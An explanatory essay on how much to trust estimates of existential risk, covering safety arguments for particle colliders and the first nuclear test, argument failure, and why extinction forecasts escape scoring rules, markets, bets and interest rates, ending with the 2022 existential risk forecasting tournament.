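Physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory faced this problem before they started the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in 2000. As Johnson describes in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the machine strips gold atoms of their electrons and sends the nuclei in opposite directions around a 2.4-mile ring of magnets. The worry was that a collision might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary atoms lack. Most theories imply that a strangelet would be harmless. But if it were stable and had a negative charge, it could attract and absorb one atomic nucleus after another until it had converted the whole Earth into the same kind of matter.

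Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, tried to put an upper bound on the risk from strangelets without relying on theories about them. They noted that the Moon's survival through billions of years of cosmic-ray impacts does not rule out the danger, because a strangelet created there would fly off at nearly the speed of light and probably break up before it could stop, whereas one created in a head-on collision between two beams might be almost at rest.

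They therefore considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Their reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. If the collider can make slow strangelets, so can these natural collisions.
2. The strangelets would drift in the galaxy until some became part of newly forming stars.
3. They would convert those stars into strange matter, and the stars would explode.
4. Astronomers see few exploding stars, so strangelets must be very rare.

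This gave a probability below 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. With 20 billion collisions a year, the annual risk would be below two in a billion.

Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the full argument. If each step had just a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be

1 − (1 − 0.0001)³⁰ ≈ 0.3%

The 0.3% chance of error is about 1.5 million times the annual risk limit of two in a billion, but it is the probability of a mistake, not of a disaster. By the formula, it adds more than two in a billion to the risk only if the chance of disaster, given a flawed argument, is more than one in 1.5 million. Dar and colleagues also made pessimistic assumptions at many steps, so some errors would have reduced the safety margin without putting anyone in danger.

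In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Kent (2003) emphasises that two in a billion is also an upper limit, not an estimate. If current theory is right, the true risk is zero. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent describes possible flaws in the limits that physicists derived from the Moon and stars, but notes that these flaws would not weaken the theoretical arguments against dangerous strangelets.

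The physicists did make some errors in interpreting their results. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that this does not follow. At a risk of two in a billion per year, the chance of destroying the Earth during that time would be about 63%.

Four physicists appointed by Brookhaven made a similar mistake. In the first version of *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, they said that limits allowing a risk of up to about one in 10,000 over ten years left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they removed the phrase, tightened the limits tenfold and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. They still considered the theoretical arguments sufficient on their own. Kent nevertheless found it troubling that the US government had authorised the experiment partly on the basis of the first version.

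Kent's published critique also contained an error. It gave the committee's highest figure as one in 5,000, twice the actual value, and Johnson repeated the mistake in 2009. The error went unnoticed for 12 years, until Johnson asked about the numbers and Kent corrected it in 2015. It did not affect Kent's conclusions.

Another example from Ord and colleagues is Tegmark and Bostrom's correction for the fact that only survivors can study the evidence. Thomas denies that any correction was needed.

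### Layers of argument at the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider, at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, raised a different fear, that it might create microscopic black holes. This is possible only if space has extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger at very short distances. Physicists expect such black holes to evaporate almost instantly through Hawking radiation, but nobody has observed this process.

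In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) supplemented the evaporation argument by considering what would happen if black holes did not evaporate. Most of the black holes would start with an electric charge. Cosmic rays would have been making charged black holes for billions of years, and their charge would have stopped them inside the Earth or the Sun, both of which still exist. So a collider could pose a new danger only if black holes lost their charge but did not evaporate.

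It is hard to explain how black holes could lose their charge but not evaporate, because similar quantum effects should cause both processes. If the effects exist, the black holes evaporate. If they do not, the black holes stay charged, and the Earth's survival is good evidence that they are harmless. This connection makes the dangerous combination less likely, even though we usually want safety arguments to be independent.

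Giddings and Mangano then supposed that a collider had made a stable black hole anyway. Its growth rate would depend on the distance at which gravity changes from a stronger form to the ordinary one. If this distance is below about 20 nanometres, the black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the solar system has left. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes created by cosmic rays would long ago have destroyed white dwarfs, which are small, very dense stars. But astronomers see white dwarfs that are more than a billion years old. Between 1.5 and 20 nanometres both arguments apply, so neither limit has to be exact. Neutron stars provide a further check.

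Ord and colleagues consider a safety case with several separate arguments much stronger than a single chain of reasoning. One bad step can ruin the conclusion of a 30-step chain, but here several arguments would all have to fail before anyone was in danger. If three arguments each had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. The actual arguments are not fully independent, since the same two physicists developed the analysis and used much of the same physics throughout. The white dwarf argument also depends on eight stars, and Johnson notes that the data for five of them came from one paper.

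Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, is more suspicious because physicists changed their safety argument several times. In 1999 they said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make black holes. Two years later, two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider might. A CERN group then relied on the argument that any such black holes would evaporate, until a leading theorist questioned it in 2004. To Johnson, this looks like physicists were searching for reasons to support a conclusion they had already reached.

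The first change shows that physicists had been too confident. The later one is weaker evidence, because Giddings and Mangano still thought evaporation very likely and, as cautious analysts should, added arguments that would hold without it. But they concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever" without estimating the probability that all their arguments fail, and Ord and colleagues did not think the report should settle the question.

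### Igniting the atmosphere

Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, scientists at Los Alamos considered whether the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, which might spread the reaction around the world. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of the test, the physicist Emil Konopinski demonstrated that this could not happen. Hours before the explosion, Enrico Fermi was still jokingly taking bets on whether it would destroy the world.

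In a 1946 report, Konopinski and two colleagues compared the energy that fusion would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that the losses always exceed the gains, so the reaction would die out. They reached this conclusion even though they assumed that nitrogen reacts far more readily than it probably does.

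Eight years later, the designers of Castle Bravo at the same laboratory also had to decide how readily a nucleus would react, and they wrongly assumed that lithium-7 would not contribute. An error in the nitrogen estimate would probably have meant a larger margin of safety, whereas any reaction of lithium-7 could only make the bomb more powerful.

Still, Kent notes that Konopinski and colleagues did not claim certainty. They mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, but gave no figure for the risk. They recommended further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

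In a 1959 interview, Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower. Kent could not see how any calculation would produce such a number. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

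Bethe considered the 1946 analysis definitive and thought that no meaningful probability could come from it. That is true of P(X|A), the probability of ignition if the argument was sound, which was zero. But in 1945 nobody could be certain that the argument contained no mistake, so a careful person would still have given ignition some small probability. Compton's figure may have been a poor estimate, but it was reasonable to try to estimate the probability.

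### Pencils, dragons and unknown probabilities

One objection to the formula is that it would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. The two possibilities cancel out, so they give no reason to hold on to the pencil.

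The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed joked that there was a minuscule probability that the Large Hadron Collider would make dragons that might eat us. Johnson answers that no critic had proposed stopping the machine on the grounds that quantum physics allows almost anything. The concern about black holes came from physicists' own theories about what this collider might produce.

The possible effects of a real experiment cancel out less neatly than they do for a pencil. Switching on a collider might create a dangerous particle, and nobody has suggested that leaving it off would do the same. But Kent concedes that basic research might also lead to a discovery that saves many lives. Counting improbable disasters but not improbable benefits would bias decisions against every experiment.

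Another objection, that doubt about an argument could lower the risk as easily as raise it, is right for moderate probabilities. But if experts report a risk of one in a billion, the true risk could be much higher and only slightly lower. The same formula lowers very high estimates. Suppose an argument implies that extinction is 99% likely, but the argument has a 20% chance of being wrong, in which case the risk would be 5%. The overall probability is then (0.8 × 0.99) + (0.2 × 0.05), or about 80%.

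Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument could also be flawed. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should accept the reported risk of one in a billion. The remaining 10% chance that the risk is one in a million still raises the combined estimate to about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

A harder objection to answer is that nobody knows P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues show why this probability matters, using the Large Hadron Collider as an example. Suppose society would accept the collider if expected deaths were at most 1,000. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the probability of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X|not A) would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues think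 it would be overly bold to assume a figure that low without a substantial argument.

Giddings and Mangano's paper gives at least some reason to put the chance of disaster well below 0.15% if its data on white dwarfs are wrong. Its calculations about stars matter only if space has suitable extra dimensions, black holes fail to evaporate and they somehow lose their charge. An error in the white dwarf data would not make any of these conditions more likely. A deeper mistake about gravity or quantum physics might, so the lower figure may not be reasonable in that case.

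The answer also depends on what counts as a flaw. Flawed arguments are common but hardly ever dangerous if any misprint counts, and much rarer but more serious if only a mistake that overturns the conclusion counts. Combining the error rate from the broad definition with the danger from the narrow one exaggerates the risk. The retraction rate of medical papers is therefore only a loose guide to how often a safety argument fails in a way that matters.

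The formula cannot produce a reliable estimate by itself, but it shows that anyone defending an overall risk of one in a billion must defend three numbers. Most safety reports discuss only one of them.

### What a court could examine

People who fear a risky experiment can ask a court to stop it before it begins, and judges have handled such requests very differently. In 1946 an American appeals court ruled that coal mining beneath a railway could be halted if it endangered lives, whatever the odds. In 1997 a court in Hawaii weighed calculated costs and probabilities, and allowed NASA to launch a space probe carrying plutonium.

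Johnson argues that calculated probabilities are of little use for the most advanced experiments, partly because an error in the assessment is more likely than the disaster. There may also be no disinterested experts. CERN has said that half the world's particle physicists come there for their research, and all five members of its safety group in 2007 worked in its own theory division. Some experiments are also meant to discover the facts needed to assess their risk, such as whether extra dimensions exist.

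A judge who cannot settle whether black holes evaporate can still examine how people reached their conclusions. *The Black Hole Case* divides this inquiry into four questions: whether the theory is too new or disputed to rely on, whether the work contains ordinary mistakes, whether group pressure discouraged doubts, and whether anyone had a personal interest in the result. Unlike an outside critic, a court can order people to testify and hand over documents. It can also compare what experts say about their own project with what they say elsewhere. The paper's example is the physicist Lisa Randall, who considered the risk from the collider negligible but warned that experts on finance can be shortsighted and have conflicts of interest.

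There was some evidence of bias for a court to consider. John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on a safety report, told a magazine that the reviews were a "foregone conclusion". CERN's chief science officer said that officials were to describe the probability of disaster as zero rather than very small.

If CERN's physicists would have called the collider safe in any case, a judge can learn very little from their assurance. But that doesn't mean the collider was dangerous, because physicists with an interest in a harmless experiment would also call it safe. Almost every laboratory employs people whose careers depend on its work, so a court that banned work on these grounds could stop nearly any large project. The people who sue can also be biased.

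Johnson recognises that frivolous objectors could block any research too complicated for outsiders to understand, and takes no position on whether a court should have stopped the Large Hadron Collider. The method seems most useful for deciding when an experiment needs outside review.

### Which flaws would stay hidden

Argument failure also occurs outside existential risk. The formula applies to bridges, medicines and spacecraft, and most of the known examples come from ordinary science. But people may not be able to discover a flaw in an argument about extinction as they can elsewhere.

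In 2007 a magnet assembly for the Large Hadron Collider broke during a test because its designers had overlooked a simple imbalance of forces, which four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had also missed. The test exposed the mistake, and engineers could correct it before the machine started. If the safety argument about black holes had contained an equally simple mistake that mattered, the corresponding test would have been to run the collider and see whether the Earth survived.

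Even that test might have taken too long to produce a result. Giddings and Mangano calculate that a black hole could take tens of thousands of years to consume the Earth in some of the scenarios they rule out by other means. Years of uneventful collisions are therefore no evidence against such a slow disaster, and they are evidence against a fast one only if its probability was high to begin with.

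People found several mistakes in the Brookhaven papers by reading them, without any accident, and flaws that a careful reader can find are not specific to extinction risks. That leaves flaws that nobody thinks to look for, such as the lithium-7 reactions in the Castle Bravo nuclear test. People learned about those because the explosion was much larger than they expected, and they survived to investigate it, which nobody could do after an extinction.

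Such a flaw might also go unnoticed in a dam's safety case for centuries, but engineers could find it once the dam failed. Argument failure is therefore specific to existential risk in the weak sense, but only for flaws that checking cannot reveal.

### Independent arguments and opposing teams

Ord and colleagues recommend that others repeat the calculations independently. This should work well for arithmetic errors. If two teams each have a 1% chance of making such an error, both will do so in only about 1 case in 10,000, and even then they will rarely get the same wrong answer.

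Repeating a calculation is less effective at revealing a faulty model and may be useless for revealing a missing theory. Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age seemed to have independent support, because physicists who calculated how long the Sun could have been shining got a similar answer. Both calculations were wrong, partly because nobody knew about nuclear energy. Many geologists gave a better warning when they argued that rock layers and fossils required much more time. Their evidence was less precise, but it did not depend on the same physics.

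An independent argument should therefore use different evidence and assumptions, not just come from different people. Ancient white dwarfs, for example, would be evidence against dangerous black holes even if the theory of black hole evaporation were wrong. Analysts can also test a theory on smaller events, if the large disaster would happen in the same way.

The physicist Francesco Calogero proposed another method, which Ord and colleagues support. A "blue" team tries to assess the risk objectively, while a "red" team tries to show that the experiment is dangerous. The teams then criticise each other's work and revise their estimates over several rounds. The red team has a reason to question assumptions that everybody else finds convenient, as Perry questioned Kelvin's assumption that the Earth was solid. Ord and colleagues believe that such methods could often reduce the chance of error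 by several orders of magnitude. That is plausible for mistakes the red team can recognise, but nobody has measured the reduction for arguments about extinction.

A red team also needs enough freedom to disagree. When Calogero published criticisms of the Brookhaven assessments, he thanked several colleagues without naming them, to avoid associating them with the view that the collider might be dangerous. Kent recommends involving experts who have no stake in the experiment, starting the research long before the experiment is due to begin, and agreeing in advance on the highest acceptable risk. The Brookhaven committee had no such limit, so its members could decide for themselves what counted as a comfortable margin.

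## Why forecasts of extinction cannot be scored or rewarded

People can judge an estimate by the record of whoever made it, as well as by the argument behind it. They compare past forecasts with what happened, then trust or pay the accurate forecasters more. This works well for forecasts of weather but not for forecasts of extinction.

### How a scoring rule makes honesty pay

A scoring rule is a formula that rewards or penalises a probability forecast once the outcome is known. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, traces the idea to Brier's work on weather forecasts in 1950. In the simplest form of Brier's rule, the penalty is (o − p)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

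Suppose a meteorologist believes that rain has a 30% chance. If she says so, her penalty will be 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it stays dry, so she expects 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If she says 10% or 50% instead, she expects 0.25. In general, someone who believes q and reports p expects a penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

This is smallest when p = q, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Statisticians call such a rule proper. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives the plain distance between forecast and outcome as an example of an improper rule. Under that rule, the meteorologist would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 30%, but only 0.30 for saying that rain is impossible.

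Brier's rule hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 3% gets a penalty of 0.94, and one who gave it 0.3% gets 0.99. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) therefore recommends logarithmic scoring, in which the penalty is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. The same two forecasters would then get 3.5 and 5.8. A forecaster who had said zero would get an infinite penalty, which no later forecasts could offset.

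### The forecaster who always says zero

After an extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Forecasters who give extinction a probability p can therefore be penalized only if it doesn't happen, by p² under the Brier rule and −ln(1 − p) under the logarithmic rule. Both penalties are smallest at p = 0, whatever the forecaster believes. The logarithmic rule's infinite penalty for forecasting zero when extinction occurs can never be applied.

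Changing the scoring formula would not solve this problem. Suppose the organisers of a forecasting contest add a bonus for high forecasts to make up for the missing penalty. Let S(p) be the score for reporting p if humanity survives. A forecaster who believes that extinction has probability q expects (1 − q) × S(p), since a score is worth nothing after extinction. The factor 1 − q reduces the value of every answer in the same proportion, so the best answer is the same for someone who believes the probability is 1% as for someone who believes it is 50%. The bonus could raise the best answer from zero to 5%, but it would do so for every forecaster, whatever they believed.

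*A Proper Scoring Rule for Validation of Competing Risks Models* (Guan, 2021) shows that a version of the logarithmic rule stays proper when some outcomes are missing for reasons unrelated to the result, such as a patient in a medical study moving to another city. Extinction is different because the event itself would leave no one to record the outcome.

Many forecasters will still be honest because they care about the truth or their reputation for honesty. But nobody can tell from the scores which forecasters are honest and which say zero because it is safe.

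### How many planets it would take

Suppose Maya gives extinction this century a 3% chance and Tom gives it 0.3%. With eight billion people alive, Maya's figure implies 240 million expected deaths and Tom's implies 24 million. If humanity survives the century, Maya will have given that outcome a probability of 97% and Tom 99.7%. The evidence then favours Tom by 0.997 / 0.97, or about 1.03 to one. Someone who started out giving each forecaster a 50% chance of being right should now give Tom 50.7%.

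If n independent planets like Earth all survived, the evidence would favour Tom by a factor of about 1.028ⁿ, which reaches 20 to one at roughly 109 planets. If one of the 109 had died out, the ratio would drop to about two to one, so a convincing test would need more planets. With 300, Maya would expect nine extinctions and Tom about one, and most results would make it fairly clear who was closer.

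Humanity has only one planet, and waiting 109 centuries is no substitute because the risk would change many times in that period. If Maya were right, humanity would also have only about a 4% chance of lasting until the end of the test. Counting nuclear war, pandemics and AI separately would not provide enough cases either, because there are only a handful of such threats and they work in different ways.

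If an equally rare disaster left survivors, the evidence would immediately favour Maya's forecast by ten to one, and people could look up who had said 0.3% or zero.

### Prediction markets and insurance

A prediction market is supposed to remove the need for a judge, because people who know better than the current price can make money by trading. But a contract that pays $100 in ten years if humanity has gone extinct by then is worthless to its holder whether the probability of extinction is 1% or 90%, because nobody could collect or spend the money. The opposite contract, which pays $100 if humanity survives, is no more informative. It pays in every future in which money is useful, so it should cost the same as a safe bond that pays $100 on the same date.

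Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, put this in general terms. The price of an asset is

V = E[M × Y]

where E means the expected value, Y is what the asset pays on some future date, and M is how much investors today value a unit of money on that date. After extinction M is zero. When analysts compare two assets that pay on the same date, the futures with M = 0 therefore contribute nothing to either price, and the ratio of the prices depends only on what investors expect if people survive.

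Some prediction markets do cover extinction. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* listed two related questions about whether AI would wipe out humanity by 2030, with prices of 7% and 12%. Traders used play money, and the second market was due to resolve as "N/A" in 2027, before anyone could know the answer. The prices may well reflect what traders thought, as an opinion poll would, but traders had no financial reason to get them right. Another market, Manifold's *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, resolves as "N/A" if every human dies, so its price is at best a probability that assumes survival.

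Insurance cannot reward accurate forecasts of extinction either. A life insurer has to estimate death rates carefully because it pays the customer's surviving heirs, but extinction would leave no heirs to pay. A company could sell cover against extinction at any price without ever paying a claim, and a sensible customer would refuse to buy it at any price. Ordinary insurers can also leave extinction out of their calculations without losing money by it. A survivable disaster large enough to bankrupt the insurer can create a milder version of this problem, but the unpaid customers would know that the premiums had been too low.

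### Paying the pessimist first

People can bet on extinction if the doubter pays the person who expects it in advance. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. In return, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), the world has not ended if biological humans remain on the surface of the Earth. If either party dies, their heirs inherit the bet.

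In a comment on the announcement, the economist Scott Sumner asked how this differs from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. The arithmetic supports Sumner. If Yudkowsky had borrowed $100 for 13 years at an annual rate r above inflation, he would owe 100 × (1 + r)¹³ in 2030, but only if the world survived. The bet costs him $200 under nearly the same condition, so it is better than the loan if r is above about 5.5%, however likely he thinks doom is. Caplan agreed that it was primarily a bet that such interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

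Belief in doom does affect whether someone wants to take money now and repay it later. If a dollar in 2017 was worth as much to Yudkowsky as a dollar in 2030, he should have accepted the bet only if he gave doom at least a 50% chance. But people also accept bets for other reasons. Caplan had never lost a public bet, and Yudkowsky wrote that he was humorously trying to use this winning streak to save the world, and that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about the probability of doom.

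Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, describes a second bet, with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and will owe $500 plus inflation in 2030. Doubling the money in less than four years means paying at least 19% interest a year. Someone with good credit could borrow at a lower rate, so Colbourn's acceptance is better evidence of sincere pessimism than Yudkowsky's.

Even a sincere bet shows only which side of a threshold each person is on. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, the optimist puts the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million, but someone who put it at one in 100 could have taken the same side. Maya and Tom would both take Caplan's side too. To tell them apart, the bet would need much finer terms. For each $100 paid now, Maya would break even at a repayment of $103.10, and Tom at $100.30. Over 13 years, a change of 0.2 percentage points in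 the annual interest rate would make as much difference. The risk of not getting paid would probably matter even more, since a person who expects the world to end has little reason to save for the repayment.

Caplan also argues that people who really expected doom would borrow massively to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who claimed to. This is some evidence against very confident pessimism. It is much weaker against someone who gives doom a 10% chance, who would still have a 90% chance of having to live with the debt. A person who hopes to prevent the catastrophe also needs money and a good reputation in futures where prevention succeeds.

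These bets can reward an error that most people share. If most people underestimate the risk of extinction, those who bet on survival will still win every bet that is paid, because extinction would leave no one to pay. Their winning records will make the low estimates look well founded.

### Reading the risk from interest rates

If prices on the same date reveal nothing about extinction, prices on different dates might. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people who expect to die soon have little reason to save. With fewer savings available, borrowers have to offer higher interest. A simple version of the standard formula for the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is

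r = ρ + δ + γg

Here ρ measures people's impatience, δ is the annual probability of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Growth matters because people who expect to be much richer later also see little reason to save now.

Chow and colleagues tested the part about growth. Using inflation-linked bonds from four countries and surveys of expected inflation from 89 countries, they found that long-term real interest rates are higher when people expect faster growth. In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was far off or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive. By March 2026 the 30-year real rate in the United States was 2.75%. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic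 Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin called this the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within historical norms.

This method could detect only a large risk in the near future. A 50% chance of extinction within 30 years would add about 2.3 percentage points to the interest rate. Maya's 3% per century would add about 0.03 points and Tom's 0.3% about 0.003, both too small to distinguish from ordinary movements in the bond market. A high rate would also be ambiguous, because investors who expect an economic boom would raise it too.

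The rate might not even rise. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. According to Andrews and Farboodi, this can happen if AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets, because everyone else may then expect to become poorer and want to save more.

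Andrews and Farboodi also studied 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. In the simplest model, with γ = 2, the fall after an average release would mean that investors lowered either their forecast of annual growth by 0.049 points or their annual probability of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters) by 0.098 points. It would be odd if faster AI progress had convinced investors that both booms and disasters were less likely, so one of the other explanations may be right, such as investors being richer and having more to save. The study is good evidence that AI news affects bond prices, but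 it does not provide a probability of extinction.

Interest rates at best measure what investors believe, and investors can all be wrong. Normally a trader who spots such a mistake can profit when events prove the others wrong. But a trader who bets on higher rates because of extinction risk profits only if other investors become worried while there is still time to spend the money. If they stay calm until extinction, their mistake never loses them money or earns the trader any.

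### Predicting other forecasters

Some researchers now compare such forecasts with one another instead of with the outcome. In reciprocal scoring, organisers divide forecasters with good records into two teams and pay each person for coming close to the other team's median forecast. If the other team is careful and trying to find the truth, your best guess at their answer should be your own best guess at the truth. Organisers can also score everyone within days, even on a question about the year 2100.

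Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. They asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. One group could win prizes for accuracy under Brier scoring, another for closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters (people with a proven record on short-term questions), and a control group by lottery. On the main measure, where lower numbers mean smaller errors, the median results were −0.53 for Brier scoring, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the lottery. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring on a second measure that covered the whole range of each forecast. Overall, this is good evidence that reciprocal scoring gets people to make an effort.

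Effort does not protect forecasters from a mistake that both teams make. In a second study, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how various policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. Without communicating, the teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They also forecast total deaths, and later counts showed that these forecasts were too low. In August 2020 their combined median for that year was 280,000 deaths, but the actual number was about 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but there had been almost 317,000 by late September.

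The incentives can even discourage forecasters from correcting an error. Suppose Tom's team and the opposing team both believe 0.3%, and Tom discovers a strong reason to think the risk is 3%. If he expects the other team to miss it, he will score better by continuing to report 0.3%. Karger and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend large teams to reduce it. If each of 50 opponents has a 10% chance of finding the same information independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams help with an overlooked article, which people can find independently, but not with an assumption the whole profession takes for granted.

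Forecasters can also agree on an answer without doing the work. If three forecasters all say pandemics will kill nobody in the next century, none of them can gain by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues show that this agreement stops being stable if the others know that at least one participant always does the work. They also suggest anonymous teams and rewards for good explanations. In a survey after the COVID-19 study, seven of 19 forecasters said their reports had sometimes differed from their exact beliefs, though usually by a small margin.

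Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions". The same caution applies to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which used reciprocal scoring. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that participants who were better at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of risk.

### Questions about early signs

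Forecasters can also answer questions whose answers will be known while people are still around. Suppose Maya's theory gives some warning sign a 60% chance of appearing by 2030 and Tom's gives it 20%. If the sign appears, it favours Maya's theory by three to one, far more than the 1.03 to one that Tom would gain from a century without extinction. Three independent signs of this kind would favour one theory by 27 to one. A sign that both theories make equally likely can't help decide between them, even if it sounds alarming.

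To find useful questions, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose building trees of events. Their example starts with whether AI does well on a test of software engineering by 2030, continues with whether the world economy grows by more than 15% a year by 2045, and ends with whether AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. They rate a sign A, for a catastrophe X, by the ratio

|mean P(X|A) − mean P(X|not A)| / average disagreement

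in which the means are taken across forecasters and the disagreement is the spread of their answers on each branch. A baseball result would score close to zero, because it should not change anybody's estimate of the risk from AI.

This ratio measures how much forecasters think a sign matters and how far they agree about it. If they all believe that rapid growth makes catastrophe more likely, growth will get a high rating even if the two are unrelated. Forecasters can check whether the growth happened, but they cannot test the last step of the tree, from growth to extinction, in time for anyone to learn from the result.

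People have begun to bet money on early signs. In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US economic output per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. At these odds, his side breaks even on average if the probability of such growth is 20%. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet on whether AI will dramatically change the world economy by the end of 2044. Karnofsky is undecided about whether the change would be good or bad.

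The winner of either bet can expect to be alive to collect. But someone who expects AI to make everyone rich and someone who expects a brief boom before extinction could both bet on fast growth, so a win would not show which of them was right about the danger.

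## How much confidence an estimate deserves without a track record

People who disagree about a risk can debate it even if no outcome will ever show who was right. If each side learns what the other knows, their estimates should move closer, and a figure they agreed on after months of argument would deserve some confidence. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was the largest attempt so far to test whether debate brings estimates closer.

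### Four months of argument

The tournament ran from June to October. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked on 172 questions, first alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and later in mixed teams. Many of the questions will have no answer for decades, so the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurate predictions of what other participants would say.

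A "catastrophe" in the tournament was an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population within five years, which is far less than an existential catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reported these median probabilities for the period to 2100:

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
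| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

Estimates varied widely around the median within each group. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecasters' median estimate.

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people look for evidence that confirms their views when results are unlikely to embarrass them. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. That fits their explanation, but also a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable.

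The format may have made persuasion harder too. Participants later recalled teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous people who communicated in comment threads. One participant often waited more than a week for a reply and by then had forgotten the details of the question.

The experts were also not a typical sample of their professions. About 42% of them and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about existential risk. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. If worried experts were more willing to join and to stay, the experts' medians overstate how worried people in their fields are.

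Participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war too. These threats work in different ways, so a person's general view of how fragile the world is probably influenced all three answers. That isn't necessarily a bias, since governments that handle one danger badly may handle others badly as well. But it means that a person's three estimates are not independent judgements.

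Predicting other participants well was strongly linked to giving low estimates. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the superforecasters in the top fifth on this measure put extinction from all causes at 0.4%, and those in the bottom fifth at 7%. Among experts the figures were 1.1% and 32%. One interpretation is that people who understand both sides of the argument find the case for low risk more convincing. A more mundane one is that people often assume others think as they do. Anyone who does this will predict the others badly if their own estimate is 32% and most people's are in single figures.

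### Accuracy after three years

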